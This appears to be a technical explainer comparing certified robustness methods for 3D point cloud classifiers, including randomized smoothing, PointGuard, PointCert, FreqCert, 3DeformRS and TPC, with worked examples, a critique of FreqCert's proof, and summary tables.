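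Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the program counts labels on a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate of p_A and upper estimate of p_B. If 760 of 1,000 copies in the toy example get the label A, the lower estimate at 99.9% confidence is about 0.72, which reduces the radius from 0.354 to about 0.29. There is still up to a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading and the radius is too large.

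The certificate is untargeted because it uses p_B, the probability of the most frequent wrong label. Replacing p_B with p_t gives a certificate against one chosen class t. If the network labels 1% of the noisy copies "table", the radius against "table" is 0.158, compared with the untargeted radius of 0.106. With this method, the runner-up label always has the smallest radius, so it is the only one that needs checking, whereas a verifier that bounds margins has to check every wrong class.

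Pérez S. and colleagues measured average radii between 0.07 and 0.10 for four networks on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points. PointNet's average was 0.09, or about 0.003 per point if all points move equally far. Mu and colleagues report l∞ radii of around 0.014 for every point in their own 1,024-point networks, so smoothing does not seem to give larger guarantees against small shifts of the whole cloud.

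### PointGuard: voting on random samples

A different kind of attacker changes only a few points but can put them anywhere. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) defends against this by classifying many small random samples of the cloud. If the attacker has changed few points, most samples contain none of them, and the network gives those samples the same labels as before.

Suppose the attacker changes 30 points in a cloud of 2,048, and each sample contains 16 points. About 79% of all possible samples avoid all 30 changed points. In the worst case, the other 21% all switch from the original label to the runner-up, so the original label is safe if it leads by more than 42 percentage points.

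The same approach covers added and deleted points, with slightly different formulas. A guarantee against the deletion of 30 points requires a lead of only 21 percentage points, and a guarantee against the addition of 30 requires 26. The guarantee is again probabilistic, because the program estimates the lead from a limited number of samples. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 samples per cloud and allowed an error probability of 0.01%.

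PointGuard, using a PointNet trained on such samples, reached a certified accuracy of 69.7% on ModelNet40 against 30 changed points. An ordinary PointNet classified no clouds correctly under an attack that changed 30 points. Against deletion, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4% for 50 points, 64.3% for 100 and 53.5% for 150. DUP-Net's corresponding accuracies under one deletion attack were only about three to four percentage points higher.

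Smaller samples are less likely to include a changed point, but they are harder to classify. With samples of 16, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than about 86 changed points out of 2,048.

### PointCert: voting without chance

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes chance by dividing the cloud into groups that don't overlap. The program converts each point's coordinates to text, and a hash function turns that text into a large, random-looking number that determines the point's group. The same coordinates always lead to the same group, regardless of the other points or their order in the file. With 10,000 points and 400 groups, each group has about 25 points.

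The network labels each group, and the most frequent label wins. An added or deleted point affects one group. A changed point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Each affected group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The number of points an attacker may alter is therefore

t = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / (2·τ)⌋

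where τ is 1 for adding or deleting and 2 for changing, and the brackets mean rounding down. If "chair" wins by 300 votes to 60, the label survives any 120 added points, any 120 deleted points or any 60 changed points. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.) This certificate is exact, since all votes come from a fixed calculation. Using the votes for one class t instead of the runner-up's gives a targeted version.

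On ModelNet40, Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 79% for PointCert against 50 altered points out of 10,000, and 0% for both PointGuard and randomized smoothing. They set PointGuard's sample size to 256 so that its accuracy without an attack would be about the same as PointCert's. About 73% of samples that size contain at least one of the 50 altered points, so even a unanimous vote could not have certified a label. With smaller samples, PointGuard tolerated more altered points, but its accuracy without an attack was much lower.

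PointCert's 79% also allows for changes to a smaller share of the cloud than PointGuard's 69.7%. PointCert's figure is for 50 changed points out of 10,000, or 0.5%, while PointGuard's is for 30 out of 2,048, or about 1.5%. With 400 groups, PointCert can never certify more than 100 changed points, or 1% of the cloud.

### Converting a radius into a number of points

To compare smoothing with voting, Zhang and colleagues convert a smoothing radius γ into a number of points:

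number of points = ⌊γ²/η²⌋

Here η is an upper limit on the distance between any two places where a point may lie. For ModelNet40, η is 2√3 ≈ 3.46, the diagonal of a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. If an attacker moves k points, each by at most η, the whole-cloud l₂ norm of the shift is at most √k·η. The radius γ covers this shift as long as √k·η ≤ γ, which gives the formula. This formula assumes that the attacker keeps all points inside the cube, whereas the voting methods allow them to go anywhere.

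Under this conversion, smoothing has almost no chance of certifying any points. Liu and colleagues, who used the same conversion, set σ to 0.5. If they tested 10,000 noisy copies at the same confidence as for PointGuard, even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only about 1.5. Squaring this and dividing by η² gives 0.19, which rounds down to zero. Certifying a single point at this noise level would take several trillion noisy copies, all with the same label. The 0% for smoothing is therefore due more to the size of the cube and the number of copies than to the quality of the classifier.

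The conversion loses the guarantee against small movements. A radius of 0.5 covers a shift of almost 0.016 for every point in a 1,024-point cloud, but the formula converts that radius to zero points. The voting methods have the opposite weakness. If an attacker moves all 10,000 points by a millionth, the text of their coordinates changes, and the hash function sends nearly all of them to new groups. The labels would probably stay the same, but PointCert can't certify that.

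### FreqCert: voting on frequencies

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* introduces FreqCert, a method intended to use voting to protect against small shifts. It groups points by a property that should change little when they move slightly.

This property comes from the graph Fourier transform, which works in four steps:

1. Connect each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer pairs a larger weight, exp(−distance²).
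2. Form the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each point's total weight on the diagonal and minus the pairwise weights elsewhere.
3. Compute the matrix's eigenvectors. Each assigns one number to every point, like a wave on the object's surface. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the surface and count as low frequencies.
4. Keep the 128 lowest frequencies, and find the one at which each point has the largest squared value. This is the point's dominant frequency.

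FreqCert then divides the 128 frequencies into 32 bands of four. For each band, it draws 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency is near the band's centre. The resulting 32 sub-clouds overlap. A network labels each sub-cloud, and FreqCert outputs the majority label.

To change the result when all 32 sub-clouds agree, an attacker has to change at least 16 votes. If one point can appear in at most κ sub-clouds, this means moving at least p + 1 points to other bands, where p is 15/κ rounded down. The certified whole-cloud l₂ radius is

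R* = (Δλ·√K/8)·√(g₁² + … + g²ₚ₊₁)

K = 128 is the number of frequencies, and Δλ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues at that index. The points' margins, in increasing order, are g₁, g₂, and so on. A margin is meant to measure how far a point's dominant frequency is from another band.

On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified some clouds at radii up to 0.12, while randomized smoothing certified none beyond 0.02. Under a PGD attack with a whole-cloud l₂ norm of 1, FreqCert kept more than 70% accuracy. It also did better than smoothing at all tested shift sizes on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 scanned real objects. Its accuracy fell faster there than on ModelNet40, which the paper attributes to noise, hidden surfaces and misalignment in the scans.

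The smoothing baseline was surprisingly weak. With its σ of 0.5, a radius above 0.02 requires only that slightly more than 51.6% of the noisy copies get the correct label, yet apparently no test cloud reached that. But Liu and colleagues chose the same σ because it made smoothing about as accurate as PointGuard when there was no attack. Pérez S. and colleagues found an average smoothing radius of 0.10 for DGCNN, the type of network used in FreqCert's main tests, although they chose the best of several noise levels. Using a smaller σ or training on noisy clouds might have removed much of FreqCert's advantage.

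### Does FreqCert's radius cover every attack?

The printed proof does not establish the radius. Its argument is that few points change bands, so few sub-clouds change their label. But an attacker can move points without changing their bands, and this changes the coordinates in the sub-clouds that the network receives.

For example, if the points of a 1,024-point cloud lie about 0.5 from the rotation axis, rotating the cloud by about a third of a degree moves it by 0.1 in whole-cloud l₂ norm. The rotation preserves all distances between points, so the graph and the dominant frequencies stay the same. With the same random draws, each of the 32 sub-clouds contains the same points as before, but rotated. The theorem makes no assumption about the network, so it would have to hold even for one that changes its label after such a small rotation, in which case all 32 votes change at once.

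FreqCert would need an additional proof that the network keeps its label on each sub-cloud when the points shift slightly. A verifier or randomized smoothing could provide this proof, but the certified radius would then also depend on that result. PointCert doesn't need such a proof, because a group without altered points stays exactly the same.

There are other gaps:

- The formula ignores the vote count. A cloud with 32 votes for "chair" gets the same radius as one with 17 votes for "chair" and 15 for "stool", where one changed vote is enough for a tie.
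- The proof keeps the eigenvectors fixed. When points move, their distances and sometimes their nearest neighbours change, and so do the eigenvectors.
- The sub-clouds are random, but the proof doesn't account for a different draw after the attack.
- One step relies on 2x + x² being smaller than x/2 for x below 1/4. This is false for every positive x. At x = 0.1, the two sides are 0.21 and 0.05.
- The factor √K moves from the denominator to the numerator between two lines. Correcting this and keeping the rest of the argument would make R* 64 times smaller. The largest radius would fall from 0.12 to about 0.002, below the 0.02 reported for smoothing, if the program uses the printed formula.

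The margin formula is also wrong, because it measures the distance from a point's dominant frequency to the nearest band centre, including the centre of its own band. A point exactly at the centre of its band, which should be the safest, therefore gets a margin of zero. Sixteen such points are enough to make R* zero, and most clouds of 1,024 points probably have that many. The accompanying text refers to the centre of any *other* band, which makes more sense. The program presumably uses that version.

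FreqCert's results are not yet certificates, although none of this proves that an attacker can change the labels it reports as certified. A rotation of a third of a degree rarely changes a real network's prediction, and the reported radii are small. The AAAI 2026 conference version of *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* contains the same theorems and leaves the proofs to the longer version.

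### Rotations and other deformations

When an attacker can only rotate or bend the whole object, the radius can be an angle or another parameter of the deformation. 3DCertify uses linear bounds to prove the label of the network itself in this setting. For rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction about the vertical axis, it certified 95.7% of the correctly classified objects. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, convert this to a certified accuracy of 81.0%. Such large ranges are possible partly because a verifier can divide the range of a single angle into short intervals and prove each one separately.

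3DeformRS applies smoothing to the parameter instead of the points. To certify rotations, it turns the cloud by random angles drawn evenly from −λ to λ and takes the majority label. The certified angle is

λ·(p_A − p_B)

If λ is 40 degrees and the two most common labels have probabilities of 80% and 10%, the certified angle is 28 degrees. An attacker who turns the object by this angle shifts the range of random angles, but most of the new range overlaps with the old one. Losing part of the old range can lower the top label's probability by at most 35 percentage points, and the new part can raise the second label's by at most 35, so at worst the two labels tie at 45%.

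Pérez S. and colleagues compared 3DeformRS with 3DCertify on the PointNets from the 3DCertify project, certifying rotations of up to 3 degrees. With 64 points, 3DeformRS certified 97.8% of the objects and 3DCertify 93.5%. With 1,024 points, the figures were 100% and 37.1%. 3DCertify does worse on large clouds because its loose bounds accumulate, which doesn't affect smoothing because it only counts labels. However, the percentages describe different classifiers. 3DCertify certifies PointNet's own label, while 3DeformRS certifies the majority label over randomly turned copies.

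For these comparisons, Pérez S. and colleagues tried up to 18 noise levels per cloud and kept the largest radius. Each test had a 0.1% chance of error, so the best of 18 could have up to a 1.8% chance of being wrong unless they corrected for multiple tests. Each noise level also defines a different smoothed classifier. In practice, one would have to fix the level in advance, or the attacker's changes might affect which level the program chooses.

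The certified angle depends heavily on whether training included rotated objects. The PointNet for ModelNet40 was trained on objects rotated about the vertical axis, and its average certified angle was 2.64 radians, or about 151 degrees. Without such training, the PointNet for ScanObjectNN averaged 0.30 radians, or about 17 degrees. The scanned objects are also harder to classify, so training may not explain the whole difference.

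TPC extends smoothing to deformations that can't be combined by adding their parameters. Two rotations about the same axis equal one rotation by the sum of their angles, so the usual radius formula applies to the angle. But two tapers in a row, each narrowing the object towards one end, are not another taper. Chu and colleagues therefore test the smoothed classifier at many degrees of tapering, this time with Gaussian noise on the points. The whole-cloud l₂ radius around each tested shape has to cover the shapes between it and the next one. For tapers from −0.2 to 0.2 and 64 points, a radius of 0.05 at each tested shape is enough if the range is divided into 16 steps. General rotations, in which the axis can also vary, need a similar grid.

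The next table gives certified accuracies on ModelNet40 with 64 points. A dash means that 3DCertify had no result for that range.

| Deformation | Range | 3DCertify | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±20° | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±60° | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±180° | – | 81.3% |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 10° | – | 69.2% |
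| Twist | ±20° | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Shear | 0.03 | 59.8% | 83.4% |
| Taper | 0.2 | 23.9% | 76.5% |

TPC's advantage over 3DCertify is small for rotations about one axis but large for twists and tapers. Some of this advantage may come from training, because Chu and colleagues trained their own networks on randomly deformed objects and rewarded consistent predictions, but took 3DCertify's results from the paper by Lorenz and colleagues. TPC's guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas 3DCertify's are deterministic.

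A certificate for one deformation doesn't cover other deformations, nor does it cover a rotation combined with independent shifts of the points. The table below compares the kinds of certificate. "Either" means the same method can rule out all wrong classes or one chosen class.

| Method | What the certificate limits | Whose label it covers | Certainty | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DVerifier | Shifts of the points, in an lₚ norm | The network | Deterministic, if the verifier is sound | Either |
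| 3DCertify | l∞ shifts, or the parameters of a deformation | The network | Deterministic | Either |
| Randomized smoothing | Whole-cloud l₂ norm of the shifts | Majority over noisy copies | Chosen confidence, often 99.9% | Either, using p_B or p_t |
| PointGuard | Number of points changed, added or deleted | Majority over random samples | 99.99% in the main tests | Untargeted |
| PointCert | Number of points changed, added or deleted | Majority over fixed groups | Deterministic | Either, using the runner-up's votes or those of t |
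| FreqCert | Whole-cloud l₂ norm of the shifts | Majority over 32 sub-clouds | Claimed as deterministic, but the proof has gaps | Untargeted |
| 3DeformRS | Parameters of a deformation, or the whole-cloud l₂ norm | Majority over deformed or noisy copies | 99.9% per test | Either, using p_B or p_t |
| TPC | Parameters of a deformation | Majority over deformed or noisy copies | 99.9% | Either, using p_B or p_t |
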